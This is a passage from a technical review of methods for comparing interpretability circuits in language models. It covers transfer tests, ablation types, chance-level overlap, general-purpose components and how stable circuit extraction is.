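A fair comparison therefore tests both directions with circuits of the same size, preferably at several sizes. An asymmetry that remains under these conditions is more interesting. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges in every circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on additions of three numbers also worked on additions of two, but a circuit found on additions of two failed on additions of three. They suggest that a one-way result means either that one mechanism includes the other or that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap.

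Random circuits of the same size show how much of a score comes from size alone. Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random sets with the same number of edges, and every circuit did better than all 100. In Feldhus and colleagues' study of models that grade text, random edges recovered almost none of the behaviour. Random circuits are easy to beat, however, because most edges have little effect on any given task.

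Circuits for other tasks are a harder baseline than random edges. Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for tasks such as addition, IOI and continuing a sequence, and ran 20 tests of one task's circuit on another task. Thirteen had a faithfulness below 0.30, but the highest, for a sequence circuit run on addition, was 0.55. A score of 0.5 between two wordings of the same task would therefore be well above the score for random edges, but no higher than some scores between different tasks.

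### Token alignment and the corrupted prompt

If a circuit includes each edge at every token or at none, sets 1 and 2 can contain prompts of different lengths. But each clean prompt still has to line up with its corrupted partner, because the test swaps activations token by token. Rai et al. and Feldhus et al. matched the number of tokens within each pair for this reason.

A circuit whose edges belong to particular positions is harder to transfer, because a mistake in matching tokens between the two sets can lower the score as much as a real difference in mechanism. Running the circuit again with its edges intact at every position helps check for such a mistake. If the score rises sharply, the tokens may have been matched wrongly, although the second test is also more lenient, which could itself raise the score.

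The corrupted prompt determines what the circuit has to do. Replacing the second "John" with "Sally" in an IOI sentence removes the repetition but leaves the rest unchanged. Edges outside the circuit can still carry the information that two people went to a store and that someone gave someone a drink, so the circuit doesn't need to supply it. If the corrupted prompt were an unrelated sentence of the same length, the circuit would have to supply that information too.

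Using different kinds of corruption for two sets of prompts can affect transfer between them. Rai and colleagues corrupted a box question by changing only the letter of the queried box, but corrupted an addition by substituting an entirely different sum. A circuit extracted under one kind of corruption may omit parts that the other kind makes necessary. This could explain some of the failure to transfer, although addition and box questions probably also require different computations.

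*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tests this effect in ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, by comparing circuits for recognising repeated segments that were extracted with different corruption strategies. The strategy clearly affected circuit size, but the compact circuits from two strategies remained highly faithful when tested with strategies that usually produced larger ones. The paper concludes that the corruption affected the size of the circuits more than the mechanism they captured. This is reassuring, but the comparison varied only the corrupted sequences, not the task.

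### The type of ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation: the level of detail in the graph, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to insert, which token positions to change, whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and whether to change the circuit or everything else. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

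Inserting zeros or random noise can put the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text, so the output may get worse even if the missing components had nothing to do with the task. Averages and corrupted activations disrupt the model less because they remove only information that varies between the prompts used.

It also matters which prompt the run starts from. The procedure above starts from the clean prompt and corrupts everything outside the circuit. Feldhus and colleagues instead started from the corrupted prompt and restored the clean activations of the circuit's edges. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring is less strict, because information from the clean prompt can also reach the output through parts outside the circuit. A restored activation already contains whatever earlier components contributed to it in the clean run.

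Recent results suggest that these choices can determine whether a circuit appears to work. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits for completing a Python function's documentation. These circuits had been selected by inserting activations from corrupted prompts. When average activations were inserted instead, two of the circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that still worked under other types of ablation generally contained most of the graph.

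Makou and colleagues found that transfer scores change too. They added the edges found only in the circuits for one range of word frequencies to the edges common to all the ranges, then measured the gain in accuracy on prompts from that range and from the others. The table gives the results for Pythia-1.4b.

| Value inserted outside the circuit | Gain on the same range | Gain on other ranges | Ratio |
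|---|---|---|---|
| Activation from the corrupted prompt | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |
| Average activation | 0.141 | 0.093 | 66% |
| Zero | 0.004 | 0.003 | too small to interpret |

The edges look almost equally useful for all words in the first row but somewhat specialised in the second. But the second ratio comes from much smaller gains, and with average activations the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant in any of the five models.

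Removing a few components may be less sensitive to the inserted value than removing nearly everything. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that learns from examples in the prompt to give sums that are one too high. Disabling a group of attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every prompt, whether their outputs were replaced with zeros, averages or values calculated for each prompt. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with zeros as with averages when they removed circuits from a model. Cross-prompt faithfulness is more likely to depend on the inserted value because measuring it can involve ablating over 95% of the edges.

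A high score is also weaker evidence under some types of ablation than others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that patching in activations from other prompts made good scores much easier to get than inserting averages did, but produced circuits that were less satisfactory explanations. Reporting transfer under both types of ablation would show how much a result depends on which one is used.

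### Preserving selected edges or all outputs of selected nodes

Researchers often extract a circuit as a set of edges but test it as a set of nodes. Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which preserves only the selected edges, from source-level evaluation, which preserves every outgoing edge of any node that sends at least one selected edge.

The difference is large even in the toy graph. Circuit P has four edges, which start at I, A and C. Preserving all of these nodes' outputs leaves 11 of the graph's 15 edges intact. Q's edges start at every node except the output, so source-level evaluation preserves the entire graph. Q would therefore have a faithfulness of exactly 1 on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the one it came from.

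Makou and colleagues measured the effect in real models, using the edges common to their circuits for all word frequencies. Across the five models, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 with only those edges intact, and from 0.51 to 0.99 with all outputs of the same nodes intact. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in Pythia-1.4b. It would be smaller for the complete circuits, which already had an accuracy of about 0.9 at edge level in the four larger models.

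Source-level evaluation can still be used to test claims about nodes, such as whether the heads in one circuit are sufficient for another prompt. But if a study reports an edge IoU of 0.4 alongside a source-level transfer score of 0.95, the transfer score was measured on a much larger circuit than the IoU. The extra edges could also lower a transfer score if they carry signals that favour the wrong answer.

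### One faithful circuit with two mechanisms

Even if a circuit passes the strictest version of the test and is highly faithful on both prompts at edge level, it could contain two mechanisms, one for each prompt. The circuit that Rai and colleagues extracted from a mixture of additions and box questions, described earlier, is an example.

They repeated the experiment with other task pairs, models and attribution methods. The table starts with the original mixture and shows how each single-task circuit did on the other task and how the mixed circuit did on both.

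| Model and method | First task | Second task | First circuit on second task | Second circuit on first task | Mixed circuit on first / second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, EAP-IG | addition | boxes | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, EAP-IG | boxes | sequences | 0.26 | −0.02 | 1.25 / 0.50 |
| GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | IOI | sequences | 0.24 | −0.47 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| GPT-2 small, activation patching | IOI | sequences | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0.84 / 0.46 |
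| Llama-3.1-8B, plain EAP | addition | boxes | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.71 / 0.08 |

Across all ten pairs tested with EAP-IG, every mixed circuit had a faithfulness of at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. In the last row, however, which used plain EAP, the mixed circuit worked on additions but not on box questions. Mixing two tasks therefore doesn't always produce a circuit that works on both, but when it does, the faithfulness scores don't reveal that the tasks were mixed.

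In GPT-2 small, a circuit extracted from a mixture of 30% IOI sentences and 70% repeated sequences was 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit extracted from IOI alone. At 40% IOI, it was equally faithful. A circuit extracted from prompts with two wordings could therefore cover both, even if one wording is less common and the model handles them differently.

A circuit extracted from two prompts together is selected to work on both, so its success on both is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. Extracting a circuit from each prompt separately and running it on the other is a better test, but it isn't conclusive. If a circuit comes from a set of prompts that use different mechanisms, it may transfer to a second set through edges that only some prompts in the first set required. A large circuit may also contain a second mechanism by accident.

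### Removing the circuit

The complementary test ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls the remaining score completeness and calculates it on the same scale as faithfulness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better.

The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose that removing the set 1 circuit in the invented case leaves a logit difference of 3.0 on set 2. The rest of the model then retains (3.0 + 1.0)/5.0, or 0.80, of the behaviour, even though the circuit alone retained 0.70. Each part can produce most of the behaviour on set 2 without the other, so the model might not depend on the circuit there.

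*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar disagreement in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. One comparison set of attention heads kept much of the model's accuracy when every other head was set to zero, but removing that set did far less damage than removing the circuit. Other heads could be duplicating what the set does, or setting the other heads to zero could have removed some that were interfering with the answer.

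The effect of removing a circuit also has to be compared with the effect of removing other components. Li and Subramani remove a random set of the same size, with the same mixture of attention heads and MLP blocks, and subtract its effect. *Circuit Condensation* tests IOI circuits in models trained to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, and reports a median accuracy of 0.52 after cutting all the circuit's edges, compared with 0.98 after cutting the same number of random edges. Only 15% of the circuit's edges made a difference when cut one at a time, which is another reason not to judge an edge's importance from its individual effect.

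Without a control, the drop in accuracy from disabling a circuit can be misleading. When Feldhus and colleagues disabled the components shared by Qwen2.5-7B's circuits for grading text, the model's accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 78% to 48%. Disabling random sets of the same size reduced accuracy to about 20%, so the grading components were less important for these questions than most other sets of that size. Without that comparison, the drop to 48% would seem to suggest that the model used the same components for grading and medical knowledge.

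A second control is to remove circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani tested this with EAP-IG circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's. A large drop on prompt 2 after removing prompt 1's circuit would be little evidence that the two prompts share a circuit if the same removal also broke unrelated tasks.

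Removing a whole mixed circuit would probably disrupt both of its tasks, so the result would not show that it contained two mechanisms. Dividing a pair of circuits into shared and exclusive parts, as Li and Subramani do, is more informative. If ablating the edges found only in the addition circuit disrupted additions but not box questions, and ablating those found only in the box circuit did the reverse, the model would be using different edges for the two tasks. If ablating the shared edges disrupted both tasks, those edges could belong to a common mechanism or be needed for almost any prompt.

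## Overlap that arises by chance and from general-purpose components

Two circuits can share components even if the model handles the two prompts in different ways. Some matches would occur even between randomly chosen sets of components of the same size. Others involve components that the model uses for almost every prompt. A raw overlap score includes both kinds of match, so a researcher needs to estimate each before treating the score as evidence of a shared mechanism.

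### The chance level

Suppose a circuit contains a of a graph's N elements, and a researcher picks b elements at random. Each pick has a probability of a/N of being in the circuit, so the two sets share ab/N elements on average. If both sets contain the same fraction k of the graph, they share k²N elements on average, and their IoU is about

$$\frac{k^2 N}{2kN - k^2 N} = \frac{k}{2-k}$$

The size of the graph cancels out, so the chance level depends only on the fraction of the graph in each circuit. If the fractions differ, the formula becomes

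$$\frac{k_1 k_2}{k_1 + k_2 - k_1 k_2}$$

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) proved this result in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, for ecologists who want to know whether two species live in the same places more often than by chance. The result is exact if every element has the same independent probability of being in a set, and a close approximation for large circuits of fixed size.

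| Fraction of the graph in each circuit | IoU expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 |

Chance overlap helps explain why node IoU is usually higher than edge IoU. Two random sets of 60 of GPT-2 small's 156 nodes share about 23 and have an IoU of 0.24. Two random sets of 500 of its 32,491 edges share about eight and have an IoU below 0.01. For circuits of these sizes, an IoU of 0.24 would be no evidence of similarity between nodes, but would be about 30 times the chance level for edges.

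Some of the overlaps reported earlier are not far above what chance would produce. The two IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* contain 68% and 73% of the nodes, so random sets of the same sizes would have a node IoU of 0.54, compared with the actual 0.64. Most pairs of string-editing circuits that Mondorf and colleagues compared had IoUs of 0.20 to 0.30. Their "prepend" circuit kept 39% of the activations, and two random circuits of that size would have an IoU of 0.24.

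Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) measured chance overlap in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*. Their circuits were sets of individual parameters in GPT-2, extracted for tasks such as judging whether a determiner agrees with its noun, whether a cat is a kind of animal, and whether a statement is risk-averse. A random 5% of the parameters shared 5% of its members with each real circuit, as expected. Real circuits containing 5% of the parameters shared 13–18% across different tasks, about three times as much. When the circuits contained half of the parameters, they shared 58–61%, which is a higher overlap but closer to the 50% expected by chance.

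### Testing whether an overlap exceeds chance

The hypergeometric test gives the probability that two random sets with the same sizes as the circuits would share at least s elements:

$$\Pr(X \ge s) = \sum_{i=s}^{\min(a,b)} \frac{\binom{a}{i}\binom{N-a}{b-i}}{\binom{N}{b}}$$

Toy circuit P has four of the 15 possible edges, toy circuit Q has eight, and they share three. There are 1,365 ways to choose four edges from 15. Of these, 392 include exactly three of Q's edges and 70 include four. The probability that four randomly chosen edges include at least three of Q's is therefore 462/1,365, or 0.34, so the number of shared edges alone is no evidence that the circuits are related.

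The hypergeometric test assumes fixed circuit sizes, which suits top-K selection, but sizes vary when components are selected by a score threshold. Chung and colleagues developed tests for data with varying set sizes, and report that hypergeometric probabilities may be inaccurate for such data. One of their methods resamples the two lists of ones and zeros separately, which breaks any connection between them, and records how far the IoU differs from its expected value.

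Statistical significance is a weak standard in either case, because with thousands of elements even a tiny overlap can be significant. In Li and Subramani's results for Gemma-2 2B, the addition circuit contains about 850 individual neurons and shares an average of 25 with the circuits for other tasks. Chance would produce about nine, and random sets of these sizes would share at least 25 in fewer than one of every 10,000 tries. Yet the shared neurons make up under 1% of the union.

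Random sets of edges are also a poor baseline because few of them form circuits. A circuit has to connect the input to the output, so every other node in it needs at least one incoming edge and one outgoing edge. Only 28 of the 1,365 sets of four edges in the toy graph meet this condition. Eighteen of these 28 share at least three edges with Q, so the probability rises from 0.34 to 0.64, which makes the overlap between P and Q even less surprising.

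### Random circuits that resemble real ones

A better baseline has more of the properties that real circuits share regardless of the task, such as connectivity. A researcher can match connectivity by shuffling the attribution scores among the edges and then applying the usual selection and pruning rules. Matching it matters most for small circuits, because most edges in a random set of 30 from GPT-2 small would start or end at a node that no other edge in the set touches.

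Chance overlap is also higher when two circuits are concentrated in the same layers. If two circuits of 500 edges were both drawn at random from the same quarter of GPT-2 small's edges, they would share about 31 edges by chance instead of eight. Shuffling scores only within each layer, or within each pair of layers, would account for this.

To match component types, the researcher calculates the expected overlap separately for each type t and adds up the results:

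$$\sum_t \frac{a_t b_t}{N_t}$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of components of that type in the model, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the numbers in the two circuits. This can change the baseline greatly if a method selects nearly all the components of a rare type.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, kept types separate for this reason. They compared circuits for the same task in text and in images, for example counting the bananas in a list or in a picture. Their circuits contained attention heads and single MLP neurons, and since the model has far more neurons than heads, they calculated an IoU for each type and averaged the two. They then adjusted the result using random circuits of the same sizes:

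$$\text{normalised IoU} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

A value of 0 means the overlap is at chance level, and 1 means the circuits are identical. The average was only 0.12 at the question tokens, which were the same in both versions, and 0.38 at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

Even after this adjustment, unequal circuit sizes limit how high IoU can be. Random circuits as large as P and Q have an average IoU of 0.226, so the normalised IoU of P and Q is (0.333 − 0.226)/(1 − 0.226), or 0.14. The maximum for circuits of these sizes is 0.35, reached when Q contains all of P.

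Sheng and Fu used a stricter baseline when they compared versions of their proof-writing transformer. They sorted connections into groups, for instance by layer and component type, and took the ten highest-scoring groups in each version. The average IoU between a dense version and a sparse one was 0.163. Random samples based on the groups' scores had an average of 0.155, and the real overlap was not significantly higher. This baseline may be too strict, because circuits that share a mechanism will have similar scores, which makes the random samples similar too.

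The chance level can also be very high when there are few elements to choose from. Two extractions from the same sparse version had an IoU of 0.78–0.80, only slightly above the 0.75–0.77 from random selection.

### Circuits for unrelated tasks

Comparing against a random circuit, even a well-matched one, doesn't account for the components that a model uses for many different tasks. For example, Ge and colleagues found that circuits overlapped well above chance for every pair of tasks, yet two sets of questions about determiners and nouns sometimes had quite different circuits.

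Li and Subramani studied this problem in most detail. They used six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- IOI
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt
- easy science exam questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC)
- harder questions from the same source

Li and Subramani used Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. Each single-prompt circuit contains the top 10% of nodes, and a task's circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of its 1,000 single-prompt circuits. They built one version of the circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks and another from individual MLP neurons.

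To measure consistency within a task, they calculated how much of each prompt's circuit was in the task circuit, a measure they call Reuse:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Here $S$ is the task circuit, $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$, and $n$ is the number of prompts. Reuse is the average containment of the single-prompt circuits in the task circuit. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the nodes, almost no node would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits, so the task circuit would be empty and Reuse would be 0.

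To measure specificity, they used the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, $\Delta_A^B$. The specificity gap for task A is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

The table compares EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with one based on different rules for passing scores backwards through the model.

| Nodes and method | Median Reuse | Average IoU between tasks | Average specificity gap |
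|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | about 0.38 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | at most 0.12 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | at most 0.12 | 26.8 points |

When circuits are made of heads and MLP blocks, most of the same components recur from one addition problem to the next, but many of them also recur when the model answers a science question. In Gemma-2, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical (an IoU of 1.00), although evaluating a logical expression has little obvious connection to choosing a name. Neuron circuits do differ between tasks, but the neurons that recur within a task make up only a small part of each prompt's circuit.

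The attribution method affected overlap more than the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits made of heads and MLP blocks had an average IoU of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits from different tasks. A reference value obtained with one method is therefore of little use for circuits extracted with another.

The small specificity gap does not prove that the tasks use the same mechanism. The Gemma-2 circuits contain between 19 and 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and setting that many to zero would probably disrupt almost any task. If removing either of two circuits ruins the model's performance, the gap will be close to zero even if the circuits differ in important ways. Too few MLP blocks also remain outside the circuit to form a control set of the same size with the same mix of components.

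Li and Subramani also removed smaller parts of the circuits, using only components that appeared on every prompt. For five of the six tasks, removing the components shared by two circuits did the most damage. Removing the components found only in a task's own circuit usually hurt other tasks about as much as that task. Addition was the exception. When the components found only in its circuit were removed, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%. So some addition components seem specialised, but components outside the overlap aren't necessarily specific to a task. They may be noise from the attribution method, or the task may need them only in combination with others.

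### The role of MLP blocks

Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. They make up 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B, but up to about half of those in its EAP-IG circuits. The addition circuit has 57 components, including all 28 MLP blocks, so any MLP block in another task's circuit is also in the addition circuit.

Li and Subramani's component counts let us calculate how much overlap this produces. The table compares the addition circuit with the circuits for the other five tasks, which have 58 components on average.

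| Comparison | Shared components | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Random components of any type | 5 | 0.04 |
| Random components, with the numbers of heads and MLP blocks matched | 20 | 0.21 |
| Actual circuits | 26 | 0.29 |

The actual IoU is about seven times the ordinary chance level but not much above the matched one. The circuits share about eight heads, compared with the two expected by chance, so the overlap isn't entirely due to the number of MLP blocks. In Gemma-2, the identical circuits for Boolean logic and IOI each consist of about 21 MLP blocks and one head. Random circuits with this composition would have an IoU of 0.63, so the observed 1.00 is much less striking than a comparison with 0.05 would suggest.

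MLP blocks may appear in many circuits because they do general work, such as recalling facts or converting tokens into a form that later layers can use. They may also appear in many circuits because different tasks use different neurons in the same block, or different features that share the same neurons. Neuron circuits overlap much less, which supports the second explanation.

Some attention heads also appear to be general-purpose. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of these heads, in layer 4, directs 76% of its attention from the last token to the marker at the beginning of the text and only 10% to the body of the prompt. This is typical of an attention sink, where a head attends mostly to a token with little relevant content. Another, in layer 15, attends to the digits in additions and to the names in IOI. It may perform a similar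 operation on both, such as finding the important words, but that would not mean the model solves additions and IOI in the same way.

Li and Subramani point out that such reuse may be useful to the model, which could apply the same retrieval operation in many contexts. A general-purpose component can therefore be a real part of the mechanism on both prompts. But its presence in both circuits doesn't distinguish these two prompts from any others.

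### Prompt format and text length

Circuits can also overlap because their prompts have the same format. When Li and Subramani used learned features as the nodes in Gemma-2 2B, 256 features appeared on at least half of the IOI prompts. Removing them left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing the top 10% of scored features on each prompt made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

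Text length can affect feature overlap as well. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, compared the features active on a text with those active on its translation. The IoU rose as the texts became longer. They considered two explanations:

- Features unrelated to meaning could dominate the score. Some might respond to a token's position in the text, while others might be weakly active because of flaws in the learned features.
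- The model could develop a fuller understanding of a text as it reads, and represent that understanding in a similar way in both languages.

To test whether the overlap came from shared meaning or from features unrelated to meaning, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentences usually had a higher intersection over union (IoU). Features unrelated to meaning should have produced similar scores at both positions, because the sentences were about equally long on average. When the English and French sentences were unrelated, the last ones overlapped less than the first ones.

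Both results favour the second explanation, although the comparison used active features rather than circuits. They also show that a single baseline may not suit every part of a text. From the first sentence to the last, the overlap between translations rose while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell, so using first sentences as the baseline for last sentences would understate the difference. Prompts in a reference set should therefore be about as long as the prompts under study, with the important tokens at similar positions.

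### Correcting for general-purpose components

The simplest remedy is to compare the observed overlap with the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks. The researcher extracts these circuits from the same model, with the same attribution method, type of node and selection rule. If unrelated circuits have an IoU of 0.56, as they roughly do in Li and Subramani's results for heads and MLP blocks, an IoU of 0.60 between two prompts is unremarkable. The same formula that corrects for random overlap can correct for unrelated-task overlap:

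$$\frac{\text{IoU} - U}{1 - U}$$

where $U$ is the average IoU between unrelated tasks. For an IoU of 0.60 and a $U$ of 0.56, the result is 0.09.

The spread between tasks matters as well as the average. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, the two sets of science questions had IoUs well above 0.56, but below the 1.00 between Boolean logic and IOI in Gemma-2. With neurons as nodes, the science questions had IoUs of 0.35 to 0.56, and no other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19. Overlap between neurons was lower, but it distinguished the related tasks much more clearly.

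Merullo and colleagues' comparison of IOI with the coloured-objects task shows why this check is useful. The circuits for those two tasks had an IoU of 0.78, but each had an IoU of only about 0.1 or lower with the circuit for the greater-than task. General-purpose components are therefore unlikely to account for most of the 0.78, although one unrelated task is a small sample and the greater-than circuit was also smaller. Li and Subramani nevertheless include the comparison among the studies that treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs them.

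Choosing unrelated tasks takes judgement, because two tasks on different subjects may both use multiple-choice questions and so both require the model to select an answer letter. Feldhus and colleagues found that circuits from two halves of the data for one grading task in Gemma-3-12B overlapped at least as much as circuits for different grading tasks. This suggests that the overlap between tasks isn't just noise from small samples. Finding out how much of the overlap is specific to grading would also require circuits for prompts that have the same format but ask for something else.

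Another remedy is to remove the components that occur in every task's circuit before calculating the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the 17 common components reduces the number shared by addition and another task from 26 to nine on average, and the IoU from 0.29 to 0.13. The result depends on the set of tasks, because adding a task can only shorten the list of common components. A component that appears in five of the six circuits would still be counted, though it is hardly specific to any task. Weighting components less the more tasks they appear in would avoid this sharp cut-off.

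Removing common components makes sense only for the comparison, since the model may need them to answer both prompts. The remaining overlap also needs testing, because components that appear in few circuits may be there because of noise. When Li and Subramani removed components exclusive to one of two circuits, they found no sign on most tasks that those components were specialised.

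## How far circuits differ when the mechanism is the same

Re-extraction overlap is the overlap between circuits extracted from two fresh samples of the same kind of prompt. It serves as an upper reference value, and the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks serves as a lower one. If the re-extraction IoU is 0.40, an IoU of 0.38 between two different kinds of prompt is little evidence that the model handles them differently. Published re-extraction values range from about 0.2 to 0.9, so a value from one model and method can't be used for another.

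### Why one computation can yield several circuits

Some of the variation comes from which prompts the researcher samples. An edge with a high score in every sample will always be in the circuit, but an edge near the cut-off may be in the circuit for one sample and not for another. Analysis settings, such as adding up an edge's scores over the prompts or taking their median, can also change whether an edge near the cut-off is included.

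Methods that prune edges one at a time are also sensitive to the order in which they test them. The best known is ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts with the whole graph, works backwards from the output, and deletes an edge if removing it barely changes the model's output probabilities. Each edge is tested with the earlier deletions in place, so the order can affect which edges remain.

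Suppose the toy model can pass the same information from I to O through either B or D, and one path is enough. If ACDC tests B→O first, it deletes that edge because the information still reaches O through D. The path through D is then necessary, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tests D→O first, it keeps the path through B instead. If both circuits also contain the main chain, they share three of seven edges and have an IoU of 0.43, even though the prompt and the model's computation were identical.

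The order in which attention heads in the same layer are tested has a large effect on the circuits found in GPT-2 small. These heads work in parallel, so there is no reason to test one before another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that when only this order changed, the circuits for IOI had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges were in all of them. Replacing deleted contributions with zeros instead of corrupted activations raised the average to 2,195 edges, of which 302 were in every circuit. EAP has no such order, but its IOI circuits changed when the prompts used different names.

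Backup components cause a related problem. Some heads in GPT-2 small contribute little to IOI until a researcher disables the heads that normally copy the name to the output. The backup heads then take over. Ablating one of the main heads may therefore have little effect, so a pruning method could delete that head and keep its backup.

Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons that circuits differ: the extraction is unstable, several small subgraphs can reproduce the same behaviour, or the model has several independent routes to the answer. They consider their results direct evidence for only the first two.

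### Repeating an EAP-IG extraction

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG circuits vary. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on IOI, subject–verb agreement and the greater-than task. They changed the data by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement (a bootstrap sample), generating new datasets, or paraphrasing the prompts. The table gives averages over tasks and models. Relative spread is the standard deviation of the IoU divided by its mean.

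| Change to the data | Mean IoU | Relative spread of IoU | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 34% | 44% |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 13% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 13% | 15% |

Surprisingly, reusing the original prompts gave less stable circuits than generating new ones. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the originals, so its lower variety may be part of the reason. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because there were no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement. On that task, the output of circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model differed from the full model's on about three quarters of the prompts.

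Many of the circuits were too small for IoU to measure their overlap precisely. Méloux and colleagues stopped adding edges once a path connected the input to the output, whether or not the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the resulting circuits had 3 to 33 edges.

They then compared seven combinations of settings on that model, varying the scoring method, the way of combining scores and the value that replaced an activation. For each task, they calculated each circuit's IoU with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest IoUs were 0.07 on IOI, 0.09 on the greater-than task and 0.53 on subject–verb agreement. But one of the IOI circuits had only three edges, two of which were among the median circuit's six, which gives an IoU of 2/7, or 0.29. All the IOI circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The low overlaps are good evidence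 that the settings matter, but weaker evidence that a model has many circuits that work well.

GPT-2 small's circuits were more faithful and more stable. Their IoUs formed separate groups instead of clustering around one average, which suggests that the method found a few alternative circuits. In that case, the average IoU would be a poor upper reference value, since few pairs of circuits would have an IoU close to it.

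A stable circuit isn't necessarily a good one, since a method could return the same wrong circuit every time. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's embeddings with strong random noise, the circuits they found were more alike than with moderate noise, but performed poorly.

### Searching for circuits that differ

The studies of repeated extraction measure how much circuits vary by accident. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* asks how different two working circuits can be if a researcher looks for different ones. Its method learns a number $l_e$ for every edge, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly to keep the edge. After finding one circuit, R, it searches for another by minimising

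$$W + a\,S + b\,T + \frac{c}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

$W$ is high when the circuit gives wrong answers, $S$ when it is large, and $T$ when the rest of the model can still do the task. The last term penalises reusing edges from R. $|E|$ is the number of possible edges, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ weight the penalties.

The researchers tested each circuit in GPT-2 small by setting every edge outside it to zero. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranked the right continuation above one wrong alternative. The docstring task is to name the next variable in a Python function's documentation, and the other tasks apart from IOI test grammar. The last column gives the overlap between two circuits found with different random starting points and no penalty on reuse.

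| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Edge IoU | Node IoU | Edge IoU without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100% / 100% | 0.041 | 0.64 | 0.185 |
| Mixed grammar | 96.8% / 92.6% | 0.051 | 0.67 | 0.264 |
| Pronoun gender | 96.0% / 95.3% | 0.062 | 0.62 | 0.210 |
| Pronoun number | 98.0% / 91.3% | 0.053 | 0.61 | 0.211 |
| Determiner and noun | 100% / 96.2% | 0.058 | 0.55 | 0.228 |
| The same, irregular nouns | 100% / 99.0% | 0.062 | 0.49 | 0.197 |
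| The same, with an adjective | 98.5% / 97.0% | 0.075 | 0.67 | 0.235 |
| The same, with both | 100% / 99.0% | 0.064 | 0.72 | 0.259 |
| Docstring | 98.9% / 100% | 0.110 | 0.93 | 0.213 |

The edge IoUs are mostly between 0.04 and 0.08. The two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, share 96 edges, and random sets of those sizes would share about 46. The overlap is therefore about twice what chance would produce, although the paper describes the IoUs as close to chance.

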